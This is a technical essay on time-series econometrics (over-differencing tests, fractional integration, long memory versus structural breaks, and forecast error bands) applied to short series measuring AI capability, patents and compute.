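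Dickey, in *Stationarity Issues in Time Series Models*, explains how to check for over-differencing with a plot of the inverse autocorrelation function. This is the autocorrelation function of the fitted model with its autoregressive and moving-average parts swapped. A moving-average unit root therefore looks like an ordinary unit root in a standard autocorrelation plot, with values that decline slowly towards zero in a rough triangle. When Dickey differences the Dow Jones index once, the inverse autocorrelations are close to zero from the second lag on. After a second differencing, they start at 0.90 and fall by about 0.1 at each lag, a sign that the second differencing was unnecessary.

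Formal tests make θ = −1 the null hypothesis. They are close relatives of KPSS. Differencing the KPSS equation, in which the series is a line plus a random walk plus noise, gives

Δy(t) = b + u(t) + e(t) − e(t−1).

The first difference is over-differenced if the random walk's steps u(t) have zero variance. If the steps have some variance, it behaves like a moving average with θ between −1 and 0. The hypothesis that the series is trend-stationary is therefore the same as the hypothesis that its first difference has a moving-average unit root. With independent errors, the score-type test that Katsuto Tanaka published in 1990 leads to essentially the KPSS statistic.

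Other tests differ in which alternatives they have the most power against. Saikkonen and Luukkonen (1993), in *Point Optimal Tests for Testing the Order of Differencing in ARIMA Models*, build tests that are as powerful as possible against one chosen alternative. Saikkonen and Luukkonen (1996), in *Testing the Order of Differencing in Time Series Regression*, apply the theory behind Tanaka's test, which seeks the most power against alternatives close to θ = −1, to regressions with other explanatory variables. Richard Davis and William Dunsmuir worked out how the estimate of θ behaves at and near −1, which made likelihood-ratio tests possible. These tests compare how probable the data are at the best-fitting θ and at θ = −1.

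Davis and Song compare the two kinds of test on samples of 50. Tanaka's test has a very small advantage when θ lies between −1 and about −0.92, and the likelihood-ratio test does better by a growing margin above that range. Tanaka's test can also be far too conservative. With certain short-run patterns in the errors, its error rate fell from the nominal 5% to 1.2% or even 0.15%, so it would hardly ever indicate that a differenced series was correctly differenced. *Parametric generalized spectrum for heavy-tailed time series* (2026) outlines a test for series with extreme values, but it needs a long series because it re-estimates the model on many shorter stretches of the data.

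### The nine quarters

For the frontier ECI from mid-2024 to mid-2026, the simple checks give the following.

| Series | Standard deviation | First autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps from the trend line | 1.58 | 0.19 |
| First changes | 1.72 | 0.14 |
| Second changes | 2.03 | −0.40 |

The standard deviations allow for the number of coefficients fitted in each row: two for the line, one for the average change and none for the second changes, whose average should be zero. Subtracting the second changes' actual average gives an autocorrelation of −0.44 in the last row.

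The first differencing raises the variance by 18%. A random walk would typically also show a rise over so short a span, so the increase alone does not indicate over-differencing. The fitted line follows the walk closely, which keeps the gaps between them small, and the variance of the changes would be about 36% higher than that of the gaps. With independent errors around a fixed trend, it would be about 125% higher, and the observed rise is below both figures.

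The autocorrelation of 0.14 is also somewhat more consistent with a random walk than with over-differencing. In samples of eight changes, the autocorrelation would average about −0.45 and seldom be positive for an over-differenced series with independent errors, while for a random walk it would average about −0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.28. But the positive value depends on the first change, 6.6, which is followed by 6.1. These are the two largest changes in the sample, and without the first, the autocorrelation drops to −0.33.

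A moving average fitted to the eight changes has its best θ at about +0.15, far from −1. In a large sample that would be evidence against the trend-stationary model, but eight changes are too few to settle whether the first differencing was needed. The best fit makes the data only 1.7 times as probable as θ = −1 does, and a random walk with drift makes them only 1.5 times as probable as a straight line with independent errors. The uncorrected KPSS statistic, which also serves as a test for over-differencing, is 0.123 and does not reject trend stationarity at 5%.

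A second differencing looks excessive. It raises the variance by another 40%, whereas the variance would typically fall by about a third if the quarterly growth rate were a random walk. The autocorrelation of −0.40 is also close to the −0.5 that unnecessary differencing creates. This evidence is not conclusive, however, because the estimated θ is only about −0.3 and a Dickey-Fuller test on the first changes, which Dickey recommends running before any test on the levels, does not reject a unit root (t-statistic −2.44, 5% critical value roughly −3.5).

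### Growth rates and acceleration plots

A chart of quarterly growth shows a series differenced once, and a chart of whether growth is speeding up shows a series differenced twice. Differencing can create reversals in both. If the frontier followed a fixed trend with independent, normally distributed errors, a quarter of above-average growth would be followed by a below-average one two-thirds of the time, and vice versa. If it followed a random walk with drift, growth rates would be independent, but acceleration would change sign from one quarter to the next two-thirds of the time, so slowdowns would tend to follow speed-ups even though the underlying process had not changed.

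The second differences of the frontier ECI are −0.5, −3.9, 0.9, −1.1, 2.7, −1.5 and 1.4. The sign changes five times out of a possible six, and either model would produce about four changes. Someone who interpreted each sign change as a turn in AI progress would have reported a new turn almost every quarter since the spring of 2025.

In annual growth rates, an error still causes a reversal, but a year later. A score that is 4 points too high raises year-on-year growth by 4 points when it arrives and lowers it by 4 points a year later, when it becomes the base of the comparison. A frontier series tracks the best score so far and can't fall, so the reversal appears as a period without growth. If the trend is 3 points a quarter and a lucky release scores 9 points above it, the series grows by 12 points in that quarter and zero in the next three, which looks like a breakthrough followed by a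 plateau.

Comparing growth before and after a date has the same weakness, because the value at that date ends one period and starts the next. If it is low, it lowers the first growth rate and raises the second. The frontier gained 4.0 points a quarter from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and 4.2 afterwards, a slight acceleration. But the value where the periods meet, GPT-5's 150.0, is 1.2 points below the trend line. If it had been on the line, the two rates would have been 4.2 and 3.8, a slowdown of 11%.

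Doubling times computed from one model to the next are even more sensitive to measurement error. METR's January estimates imply 0.58 of a doubling in the 109 days between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, or a doubling time of about 190 days. Even if three quarters of the error variance is common to both models and cancels, an error of one standard deviation in GPT-5's horizon changes the doubling time to about 130 or 340 days, depending on the error's direction. Epoch AI's acceleration study is less affected because it fits curves to the whole record and tests them on later data. The artefact is worst in plots that join neighbouring points.

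### Reasons to difference anyway

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry have long defended differencing as protection against structural breaks. If the level of a series jumps and the forecaster doesn't notice, every forecast from the old trend line is off by the size of the jump. A forecast that starts from the latest value already includes the jump.

If the errors are independent and the slope is known, the trend line's forecast has an error variance of σ² when there has been no jump. Forecasting from the latest value instead, as differencing does, doubles that variance because the forecast also carries the latest value's error. An unnoticed jump of size δ raises the line's mean squared error to σ² + δ². Differencing is therefore more accurate once the jump exceeds one standard deviation, about 1.6 ECI points. For a possible jump of 6 points, differencing has the lower expected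 squared error if the chance that one has just happened is above 7%. AI series have changed pace recently enough for that to be a reasonable worry. A change of slope is harder to protect against, since differencing once corrects the level but keeps the old growth rate. Forecasters who want protection from that too can difference twice, but this adds more error when nothing has changed.

But differencing also makes the estimated growth rate less precise, which matters more the further ahead the forecast reaches. It also discards long-run relations between series. Chen and Wang (2026) note in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that a model in differences alone is misspecified for cointegrated series, because it omits the term that pulls them back together. If China's AI and AI-robot patents are linked as Guidetti and colleagues found, such a model would ignore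 a widening gap between them, even though that gap predicts growth over the next few years.

### A controlled experiment

Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, measured these harms on artificial data. They simulated 18 kinds of process, 13 times each, as weekly series of 220 values. They applied ten treatments to each series, one of which left it unchanged, and forecast each result with five models at horizons of 4, 12 and 24 weeks. They then converted the forecasts back to the original scale and divided their average absolute error by the average absolute one-week change in the training data, so a lower score is better.

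Across all processes, first differencing scored 2.07, slightly worse than leaving the series alone (1.98) and worse than removing a straight line (1.81). The averages by type of process are more informative.

| Process | No treatment | First differences | Straight line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.88 | 1.15 | 0.88 |
| Trend-stationary | 2.79 | 2.08 | 1.95 |
| Difference-stationary | 2.46 | 2.51 | 2.31 |
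| Carry-over of 0.90 to 0.99 | 2.25 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Structural break | 1.56 | 1.17 | 1.24 |

Differencing a series that was already stationary raised the error by 31%, the clearest harm from over-differencing in the results. Malla and Hu write in their discussion that differencing increased the error for trend-stationary series, but in their own figures it reduced the error from 2.79 with the trend left in to 2.08. Differencing did only slightly worse than removing a linear trend.

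The difference-stationary row is odd in the other direction, because differencing is the textbook treatment for these series and it did not help. Malla and Hu explain that their models can follow a wandering trend without differencing. Chance may also play a part, since the experiment contains 35,099 forecasts but only 234 simulated series, of which 26 are difference-stationary.

Differencing beat the straight line on series with a break, as Clements and Hendry would expect, but the margin was small and the comparison again covered only 26 series. Their argument is mainly that differencing protects forecasts against a recent jump. The comparison largely did not test this, because the breaks came halfway through each series, long before the forecasts began.

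Malla and Hu also compared rules for choosing a treatment. They measured each rule's regret, the gap between its score and that of the best treatment for each series. Always differencing had the highest regret, 0.93. Following the ADF and KPSS tests reduced it to 0.65, and choosing whichever treatment had forecast best on held-out data reduced it to 0.37. The last figure may be too low, because the held-out weeks seem, from Malla and Hu's description, to overlap with the weeks used for the final scores. On nine real series, from air travel and retail, differencing again did worse on average than no treatment (1.46 against 1.18), but it did better on the air-travel series, the one with a strong trend. Malla and Hu caution that choosing by held-out error is unreliable for a single short series. The frontier ECI since mid-2024 is an extreme case, because holding out a year of it would leave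 only five values for estimation.

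## Long memory and fractional integration

Many economic series wander too far to be stationary around a trend, yet look over-differenced after being differenced once. Clive Granger and Roselyne Joyeux in 1980, and Jonathan Hosking in 1981, proposed differencing such series a fractional number of times. Researchers then estimate the order of integration, d, which describes how slowly shocks fade. But a useful estimate of d needs far more data than most AI series contain.

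### The fractional difference

Let L be the lag operator, which replaces each value with the previous one, so that Ly(t) = y(t−1). The first difference is then (1 − L)y(t), and the second is (1 − L)²y(t). The binomial expansion extends this to powers that are not whole numbers:

(1 − L)^d = 1 − dL − [d(1 − d)/2]L² − [d(1 − d)(2 − d)/6]L³ − …

The weights follow the recursion w(k) = w(k−1)·(k − 1 − d)/k, with w(0) = 1. If d = 1, the weights are 1, −1 and then zeros, which gives the ordinary difference. If d = 0.4, they are 1, −0.4, −0.12, −0.064, −0.042, −0.030 and so on. A fractional difference of order 0.4 therefore subtracts 40% of the previous value, 12% of the one before that, and a shrinking share of every earlier value.

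The fractional differencing weights add up to zero over an unlimited past, so differencing removes any constant level. In a short series, it removes only part of that level. For d = 0.4, the weights still add up to 0.29 after eight lags. In a series of nine ECI values, all around 150, the constant level alone would add about 43 points to the last differenced value (own calculation, like all unattributed figures below). The analyst must therefore subtract a starting level or trend first, and the estimate of d depends on how this is done.

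### The ranges of d

Inverting the expansion gives s(k), the share of a shock that remains after k periods. It starts at s(0) = 1 and follows s(k) = s(k−1)·(k − 1 + d)/k. For large k, it is close to k^(d−1)/Γ(d), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The table applies this formula to quarterly data and includes, for comparison, a stationary series in which 90% of a shock carries over from each quarter to the next.

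| Model | After 1 quarter | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over of 0.9 | 90% | 66% | 12% | 1% |
| d = 0.4 | 40% | 19% | 7% | 5% |
| d = 0.7 | 70% | 50% | 31% | 25% |
| d = 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| d = 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| d = 1.2 | 120% | 148% | 199% | 228% |

The series is stationary when d is below 0.5. Its variance is proportional to the sum of the squared shares of past shocks that remain in it, and Hualde and Nielsen (2022), in *Fractional integration and cointegration*, explain that this sum is finite only if d is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, each shock still fades, but so slowly that the remainders of old shocks accumulate and the series moves further from its trend over time. At d = 1 shocks do not fade, and above 1 their effect on the level grows.

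With d = 0.9 a shock takes about 130 years to lose half its size, so a forecast for 2035 would hardly differ from one based on a unit root. The difference between 0.4 and 0.9 matters much more, and ordinary unit-root tests detect it poorly. Hualde and Nielsen note that the Dickey-Fuller and Phillips-Perron tests have low power against fractional alternatives because they were designed to detect short-memory ones.

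### The Hurst exponent

Studies outside econometrics often report a Hurst exponent, H, which describes how fast the running total of a series grows. If the series is stationary with order d, the typical size of its total after T periods is proportional to T^(d + 1/2), so H = d + 1/2.

The d in this formula describes the series used to compute the running total, and published figures do not always make clear whether that series was the levels or the changes. If an analyst reports H = 0.9 using the gaps between a series and its trend line, the levels have d = 0.4 and the effects of shocks fade. If the analyst used the quarterly changes, the changes have d = 0.4, so the levels have d = 1.4 and the effects of shocks grow. A random walk with drift has H = 0.5 when calculated from its changes, because those changes have no memory.

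### Estimating d

The oldest estimator, the rescaled range, comes from Hurst's work. The analyst subtracts the mean from the series, computes the running total, and divides the range of that total by the standard deviation of the series. The slope of the logarithm of this ratio against the logarithm of the sample length estimates H. Ordinary short-run autocorrelation also widens the range, so the method produces too many false findings of long memory. In 1991 Andrew Lo replaced the standard deviation with a long-run version that includes the first few autocorrelations. He divided the ratio by √T and derived a 5% test, which rejects short memory if the result falls outside roughly 0.81 to 1.86. For the eight ECI changes since mid-2024, the result is 1.12 without the correction and 1.05 with one autocorrelation included. Both values are compatible with short memory in the changes, and so with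 d = 1 in the levels, but eight observations are too few to rule out much.

Most modern estimators use the periodogram, I(λ). It splits the variation in a series into cycles and measures how much each contributes. A sample of T observations has usable frequencies λ_j = 2πj/T, where j is the number of complete cycles in the sample. Long memory makes the slowest cycles very strong, because the spectrum, which the periodogram estimates, behaves near frequency zero like

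f(λ) ≈ Gλ^(−2d),

where G is a constant. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope −2d. John Geweke and Susan Porter-Hudak proposed in 1983 to fit that line by least squares to the m lowest frequencies and divide the slope by −2. This is the log-periodogram regression, often called GPH. It leaves the faster cycles out, so the analyst needs no model of short-run behaviour.

The local Whittle estimator uses the same frequencies but maximizes an approximate likelihood instead of fitting a line. In practice it minimizes

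log[(1/m) Σ λ_j^(2d) I(λ_j)] − (2d/m) Σ log λ_j.

Informally, the local Whittle estimator searches for the d at which multiplying the periodogram by λ^(2d) makes it flat. Its standard error in large samples is 1/(2√m), compared with π/√(24m) for GPH, whose variance is therefore about 1.6 times as large. The basic version works for d between −0.5 and 0.5. The exact local Whittle estimator, which Katsumi Shimotsu and Peter Phillips published in 2005, fractionally differences the data for each candidate d before computing the periodogram. It covers non-stationary series without losing precision.

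A third approach specifies the short-run behaviour in full. An ARFIMA model combines a fractional difference with a few autoregressive terms, which carry over past values, and moving-average terms. Maximizing its likelihood estimates d and the short-run coefficients together. If the model needs no short-run terms, the standard error of d is about 0.78/√T, or 0.06 with 180 observations. The drawback is the risk of choosing the wrong short-run terms. Hualde and Nielsen point out that an autoregressive coefficient of one with d = 0 describes the same process as no autoregressive term with d = 1. When the coefficient is high, it is hard to distinguish the two explanations by their likelihood.

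### Testing a particular value

In Peter Robinson's 1994 score test, the analyst picks a value d₀, takes the fractional difference of that order, and checks whether the resulting series still has long memory. The statistic follows a normal distribution in large samples whatever the value of d₀, so the test needs no special tables. The values of d₀ that the test does not reject form a confidence interval for d. Bensalma and Bentarzi (2012), in *Testing the fractional integration parameter revisited*, list two criticisms from earlier work. The error rate of such tests strayed far from its nominal level in simulations, and a rejection does not indicate the correct d.

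Juan Dolado, Jesús Gonzalo and Laura Mayoral extended the Dickey-Fuller regression in 2002. They regress the ordinary change on a fractional difference of the previous level:

Δy(t) = ρ·(1 − L)^(d₁) y(t−1) + e(t).

The fractional Dickey-Fuller test compares the null d = 1 with the alternative d = d₁, where the analyst must choose d₁. Setting d₁ = 0 gives the original Dickey-Fuller test. The t-statistic is approximately normal when d₁ is at least 0.5 and needs special critical values when d₁ is smaller. Bensalma and Bentarzi object that the true order may be neither 1 nor d₁, in which case either conclusion is wrong. Their version tests whether d is at least d₀ by regressing (1 − L)^(d₀) y(t) on (1 − L)^(d₀−1) y(t−1), and it uses the ordinary Dickey-Fuller tables. They develop it mainly for series with independent shocks and no trend, which limits its use on AI data.

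AI series nearly always have a trend, and the methods deal with one in different ways.

| Method | Treatment of a linear trend |
|---|---|
| Rescaled range | Removes only a mean, so the input should be changes. A trend left in the input pushes H towards 1 |
| GPH and local Whittle | Ignore a constant mean but not a trend. The analyst differences first and adds one to the estimate |
| Exact local Whittle | Needs a modified version for an unknown mean or trend |
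| ARFIMA likelihood | Has no simple solution. Differencing and adding one does not work for every d |
| Robinson's score test | Estimates a constant and trend by least squares separately for each d₀ |
| Fractional Dickey-Fuller | Has no trend term in its basic form, so the analyst must remove the trend first |

Differencing the data before applying GPH or local Whittle is the usual remedy, but it fails when the series is trend-stationary. The differenced series then has d = −1, which is outside the range where these estimators are reliable. Tapering, which gives less weight to observations near both ends of the sample, can remove the influence of a trend without differencing, but it makes the estimate less precise.

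### How many observations an estimate needs

The precision of GPH and local Whittle depends on the number of frequencies, m, which must be much smaller than T because the power law holds only for slow cycles. The rows below use m = T^0.65, a common choice. The formula 1/(2√m) assumes that m is large. The last column instead uses the curvature of the local Whittle likelihood, which gives 1/(2√Σν²), where ν is log j minus its average over the m frequencies.

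| Sample | Frequencies, m | 1/(2√m) | From the curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 quarterly values | 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 39 annual values | 10 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 180 monthly values | 29 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 468 monthly values | 54 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

For a series of nine quarters with a true order of integration of 0.5, a standard error of 0.25 puts a typical estimate two standard errors below 1, at the edge of significance. A 5% test would therefore reject a unit root only about half the time. With a more realistic standard error of 0.48, the rejection rate would fall below one in five. Nine observations also have only four frequencies, and the fastest is a cycle of 2.25 quarters, which is unrelated to long memory.

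For the eight quarterly changes in the frontier ECI since mid-2024, the local Whittle estimate with four frequencies (m = 4) is 0.38, which implies d = 1.38 for the index. The 95% interval for d runs from about 0.4 to 2.3, so it includes both a stationary series and one whose growth rate is a random walk. Dropping the highest frequency raises the estimate of d to 1.80. Hualde and Nielsen recommend trying several values of m and treating strong sensitivity to m as a warning, which applies here because dropping one frequency shifts the estimate by 0.4.

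With fifteen years of monthly data, 0.5 and 1 are easy to distinguish because they are more than four standard errors apart. Detecting the difference between 0.9 and 1 80% of the time would require a standard error of about 0.036, which takes 196 frequencies, or about 280 years of monthly data.

These standard errors do not account for bias. A short-memory series whose deviations fade slowly resembles a long-memory one over any limited range of cycles. Suppose 90% of a deviation remains after a month, so that 28% remains after a year and 8% after two. The true d is zero, but with 180 months and 29 frequencies, GPH would give about 0.75 on average. Using only the 13 lowest frequencies reduces this to about 0.60, and the fall as m shrinks is a sign of the bias. An analyst who ran only the first regression would wrongly reject d = 0 with great confidence.

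One response is to fix d in advance instead of estimating it. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) tested this on inflation and the volatility of financial prices, and setting d = 0.5 gave the best forecasts overall, ahead of methods that estimated d. Neither series climbs steadily as ECI does, so the result may not apply to AI. Still, with only nine quarters of data, a sensible fixed value is unlikely to do worse than an estimate whose interval is almost two units wide.

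### AI series that may be long enough

Among the established measures, monthly counts of AI patents are the best candidate for a long-memory test. Guidetti and colleagues used annual counts for 1980 to 2018, but filings have dates, so the same records could yield 468 monthly values. The monthly series would have a seasonal pattern and, in the early years, months with few or no filings. The breaks in growth that Guidetti and colleagues found after 2010 would also raise the estimate of d.

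Fifteen years of monthly training compute totals would provide 180 values. One giant training run can account for most of a month's total, so the series would be very noisy, and noise biases estimates of d downwards. Converting the data into a cumulative stock, such as total installed computing power, has a much larger effect because summing a series raises d by exactly one. If monthly additions have d = 0.4, the installed total has d = 1.4. Interpolating between quarterly company reports would also make the series artificially smooth.

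Granger showed in 1980 that adding up many short-memory series with different carry-overs can also produce long memory. After a few years a shock persists only in the parts with carry-overs close to one, so its effect on the total fades slowly. In his model the carry-overs follow a beta distribution, whose parameter q determines how many of them lie near one. The total has d = 1 − q/2, so q = 1.2 gives d = 0.4. Industry-wide compute adds up companies that adjust at different speeds, so long memory in the total would not imply that any single company's investment has it.

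Rental prices for AI chips are available at short intervals, and three years of daily quotes would give more than a thousand values. The T^0.65 rule would then use about 94 frequencies and give a standard error of 0.05. But only three of those frequencies correspond to cycles of a year or longer, so the estimate would mainly describe how price shocks fade over weeks and months. Applying it to a five-year forecast assumes that the same power law continues. The series may also jump in level, because providers may leave a listed price unchanged for weeks and then move it in one step, and because an index must at some point replace an old chip with its successor.

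Daily token volumes, the amounts of text that AI models process each day, cover the same short span and have a weekly cycle that the analyst must remove. When a large customer or a new platform enters the data, the recorded volume jumps permanently, even if overall use has not changed. Such jumps can look like long memory.

### Why occasional breaks imitate long memory

When a series shifts once in level, observations on the same side of the break resemble each other even if they are years apart, which keeps the autocorrelations from decaying at the usual exponential rate. Diebold and Inoue (2001), in *Long Memory and Regime Switching*, worked out when such shifts produce the same autocorrelation pattern as a fractional d.

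One of Diebold and Inoue's models is the process of occasional level shifts that Haldrup and colleagues discuss, with a shift probability of p in each period. The variance of the accumulated shifts after T periods is pTσ², where σ² is the variance of one shift. If p is the same in samples of any length, this variance grows in proportion to T, as in a random walk. If p is instead smaller in longer samples, in proportion to T^(2d−2), the variance grows as T^(2d−1), the rate for a series with fractional order d. With d = 0.5, p is proportional to 1/T and the expected number of breaks is the same at every sample length, so a series with a handful of breaks scales as if d were about 0.5. They present the shrinking probability as a thought experiment about samples that happen to contain few breaks.

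The 1999 draft of *Long Memory and Structural Change* gives an example with 10,000 observations and a 1% chance of a shift in each period. The log-periodogram regression on 100 frequencies yields d = 0.785. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.064, so the estimate is more than three standard errors below 1 and twelve above 0. The true d is 1 because every shift is permanent. Another model in the draft, in which the level switches back and forth between two values, has a true d of 0 but can also appear fractional. An estimate between 0 and 1 is therefore compatible with shocks that last forever, fade quickly, or fade slowly.

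Most breaks in AI series have been changes of slope, which differencing turns into shifts in level. The differenced series then appears to have long memory, and the original series appears to have an order of integration between 1 and 2. In the worked series, the local Whittle estimate of d is 1.62 using all thirteen differences, which include the shift to a faster pace in 2024, and 1.38 using only those since mid-2024. The full-sample estimate is higher, as expected if the break inflates d, but the gap is smaller than the standard error of either estimate. Conversely, break tests often report breaks in series that have only long memory.

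### Tests that try to separate the two

*A Test Against Spurious Long Memory* (Qu, 2011) takes stationary long memory as the null and a regime change or a smoothly varying trend as the alternative. The test uses the derivatives of the local Whittle likelihood. Under true long memory, the spectrum follows one power law across all low frequencies, so the estimate of d should be about the same with the five lowest frequencies as with the twenty lowest. Level shifts mostly affect the lowest frequencies, so the estimate falls as higher ones are added. The test adds frequencies one by one and rejects the null if the departure from a single power law becomes too large at any point. The R package *SpuriousMemory* (Qu and Kim, 2025) implements the test. The null covers only stationary series, so an AI trend series needs detrending or differencing first.

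*Simple (but effective) tests of long memory versus structural breaks* (Shimotsu, 2006) proposes two tests based on other properties of long memory. Every part of a fractionally integrated series has the same order d, so the first test splits the sample, estimates d in each part and compares the results with the full-sample estimate. The second fractionally differences the series using the estimated d, then applies KPSS and Phillips-Perron tests to the result and its running total, because differencing a true long-memory series should leave only short memory. A related procedure by Arek Ohanissian, Jeffrey Russell and Ruey Tsay compares estimates of d at different levels of aggregation, since monthly, quarterly and annual totals of a long-memory series should all have the same d.

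All these tests need more data than estimating d does. Splitting 180 months into four parts leaves 45 values in each, which gives about 11 frequencies and a standard error of at least 0.15 for d. The estimates from two parts would have to differ by more than 0.4 to be significantly different. A test for a break in an AI series would therefore reject long memory only if the break were very large, and a failure to reject would be weak evidence for long memory.

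The distinction between occasional breaks and fractional integration matters for forecasting. After a break, the best forecast starts from the new level, whereas under long memory with d below 1 it moves part of the way back towards the old trend. Diebold and Inoue doubt that the labels "true" and "spurious" long memory have much value, since breaks and fractional integration describe the same pattern in their models. That view is reasonable if the only purpose is to summarize past autocorrelations.

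### Published estimates

Searches found no published estimate of d for AI patents, AI publications or training compute. The closest AI-related estimates are for share prices. Belhouichet, Caporale and Gil-Alana (2025), in *Persistence in Stock Returns*, applied Robinson's test to daily data from January 2023 to June 2025 for three exchange-traded funds that hold AI and robotics companies. Their estimates of d were 0.98, 1.00 and 0.99, and all the 95% intervals lay between 0.93 and 1.05. Allowing for autocorrelated errors widened the intervals but barely changed the estimates.

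Belhouichet and colleagues describe their data as returns, but their estimates seem to be for prices. The fitted starting values are price levels, such as 3,837 for the S&P 500 index, and their own ADF tests reject a unit root in returns at the 1% level, which is hard to reconcile with d = 1. They conclude that AI funds adjust slowly to news, which would mean an inefficient market. But a price in an efficient market should behave much like a random walk, so if the estimates are for prices, the funds resemble ordinary shares. The result would then reveal little about how long shocks to AI capability last.

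Studies of innovation in general find high values of d. In *Persistence analysis of research intensity in OECD countries since 1870*, Solarin, Gil-Alana and López Martínez examined how much research 16 countries do relative to their size, using annual data up to 2018. They found d significantly above 1 in every country except Spain and concluded that policies to promote research have long-term effects. Allowing for non-linear trends made little difference. However, the period includes two world wars, and smooth trends cannot capture abrupt breaks, so some of the persistence may come from these breaks.

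Marinko Škare and co-authors have applied fractional integration to total factor productivity, the output an economy obtains from given amounts of labour and capital, in work on the "AI paradox". A permanent shock to AI capability could take years to affect productivity, or never affect it measurably, so an order of integration estimated for one cannot be used for the other.

*Leveraging latent persistency in United States patent and trademark applications* (2021) calculated Hurst exponents (H) for US patents of all kinds and for trademarks, using moving windows of monthly data from 1977 to 2016. The exponent for patents rose from about 0.5 to about 1 between 1980 and 1990, and the exponent for trademarks rose by the same amount in about three years. If the change is real, the persistence of shocks varies over time, and a single d for the whole period would be misleading. But faster growth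 within a window also pushes H towards 1 unless the analyst removes the trend first, so the rise may partly reflect faster growth in applications.

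## Forecasts and error bands under each model

The order of integration, d, determines how quickly forecast errors grow with the forecast horizon, so uncertainty about d makes the width of the error band uncertain too. The nine quarters of ECI data from mid-2024 to mid-2026 are compatible with a trend line, a random walk with drift and a wide range of fractional orders. For mid-2028, eight quarters after the last value, the central forecasts of a trend line, a random walk and a twice-differenced model lie within about 7 points of each other, but the widest error band is nearly ten times as wide as the narrowest (own calculations, like all results for the worked series below).

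### Accumulated shocks

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the slope and d exactly. A forecast for h periods ahead can then miss only because of shocks that arrive in the meantime. If s(k) is the share of a shock that remains after k periods, the forecast error is

s(0)e(T+h) + s(1)e(T+h−1) + … + s(h−1)e(T+1),

where T is the last observed period. With independent shocks of variance σ², the variance of this error is

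σ²[s(0)² + s(1)² + … + s(h−1)²].

The models differ only in the values of s(k):

- For a trend line with independent errors, s(0) is 1 and the rest are zero, so the variance is σ² at every distance. If a share ρ of each departure carries over, s(k) = ρ^k and the variance levels off at σ²/(1 − ρ²).
- For a random walk with drift, every s(k) is 1 and the variance is hσ².
- For a twice-differenced series, each shock raises the growth rate permanently. After k periods it has added to the level k + 1 times, so s(k) = k + 1 and the variance is σ²h(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6.
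- For a fractionally integrated series, s(k) = s(k−1)·(k − 1 + d)/k, which gives the other cases when d is 0, 1 or 2.

For large k, s(k) is close to k^(d−1)/Γ(d), so its square is roughly proportional to k^(2d−2). The sum of these squares from 1 to h grows as h^(2d−1) when d is above 0.5. The variance therefore grows in proportion to h for a random walk (d = 1) and to h³ for a series that needs differencing twice (d = 2). When d is 0.5, the variance grows with the logarithm of h, and when d is below 0.5, it approaches a limit.

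The table shows the standard deviation of the forecast error as a multiple of the one-step shock, assuming the slope and d are known.

| Order d | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead | 40 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 1.25 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 14.3 | 149 |

An error in d within the range 0.5 to 1 changes the one-year-ahead result by less than a factor of two and the ten-year-ahead result by a factor of four. Errors have a larger effect when d is above 1, since moving from 1 to 1.25 more than doubles the ten-year result.

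### Error in the estimated slope

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the slope, and any mistake in it grows with every period. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out the consequences for a random walk with drift, which they used to forecast the logarithm of the unit cost of 53 technologies. If b is the true drift and b̂ the average of the last m changes, the error h periods ahead is

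h(b − b̂) + e(T+1) + … + e(T+h).

The first term is the slope error and the rest are the accumulated shocks. The average of m changes has variance σ²/m, so the slope error contributes h²σ²/m. The accumulated shocks contribute hσ². The two parts are independent because b̂ depends only on past shocks, and the total variance is

σ²(h + h²/m).

The two parts of the forecast variance are equal when the horizon h equals the number of observed changes m. At longer horizons, error in the slope contributes more. With eight changes and a forecast eight quarters ahead, each part contributes 8 times the variance of a one-step shock, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is 4 times that of a one-step shock, instead of the 2.8 times in the table.

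The forecaster must also estimate σ. Farmer and Lafond show that the error divided by its estimated standard deviation then follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. With eight changes (m = 8), a 95% band extends 2.36 estimated standard deviations each way instead of 1.96, and the average squared forecast error, in units of the estimated variance, is (m − 1)/(m − 3) = 1.4 times h + h²/m.

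Trend lines have a slope error too, and it also grows with the square of the horizon. Farmer and Lafond credit this result to Sampson, who derived it in 1991. For a line fitted to T equally spaced values with independent errors, the forecast variance is

σ²[1 + 1/T + 12(h + (T − 1)/2)²/(T(T² − 1))].

For nine values and a forecast eight quarters ahead, the three terms of the forecast variance are 1, 0.11 and 2.4. More than two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty in the slope, even though shocks do not last in this model. The slope term shrinks quickly as data accumulate, and with eighteen quarters it would fall from 2.4 to 0.56. The corresponding term for the random walk, with seventeen changes, would fall only from 8 to 3.8.

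When the fractional order d is between 0.5 and 1.5, the average change over a record of length m, which estimates the slope, has a variance roughly proportional to m^(2d−3). At forecast horizon h, the ratio of the variance from slope error to the variance from accumulated shocks varies as (h/m)^(3−2d). A longer record therefore reduces the slope's share of the forecast error more when d is low.

### The forecasts for mid-2028

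The table applies the first three models to the nine quarters.

| Model | Starting value | Step per quarter | Forecast for mid-2028 | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | 162.3 | 3.72 | 192.1 ± 7.0 | 185.1 to 199.1 |
| Random walk with drift | 162.5 | 4.06 | 195.0 ± 16.3 | 178.7 to 211.3 |
| Twice differenced | 162.5 | 4.60 | 199.3 ± 69 | 131 to 268 |

The trend-line forecast starts from the line's value in mid-2026, and the other two start from the latest score. That score is only 0.2 points above the line, so the starting point hardly matters here. If the latest score had been 5 points above the line, the random-walk forecast would have carried all 5 points forward to 2028, and a forecast with d = 0.7 would have carried forward about 2.

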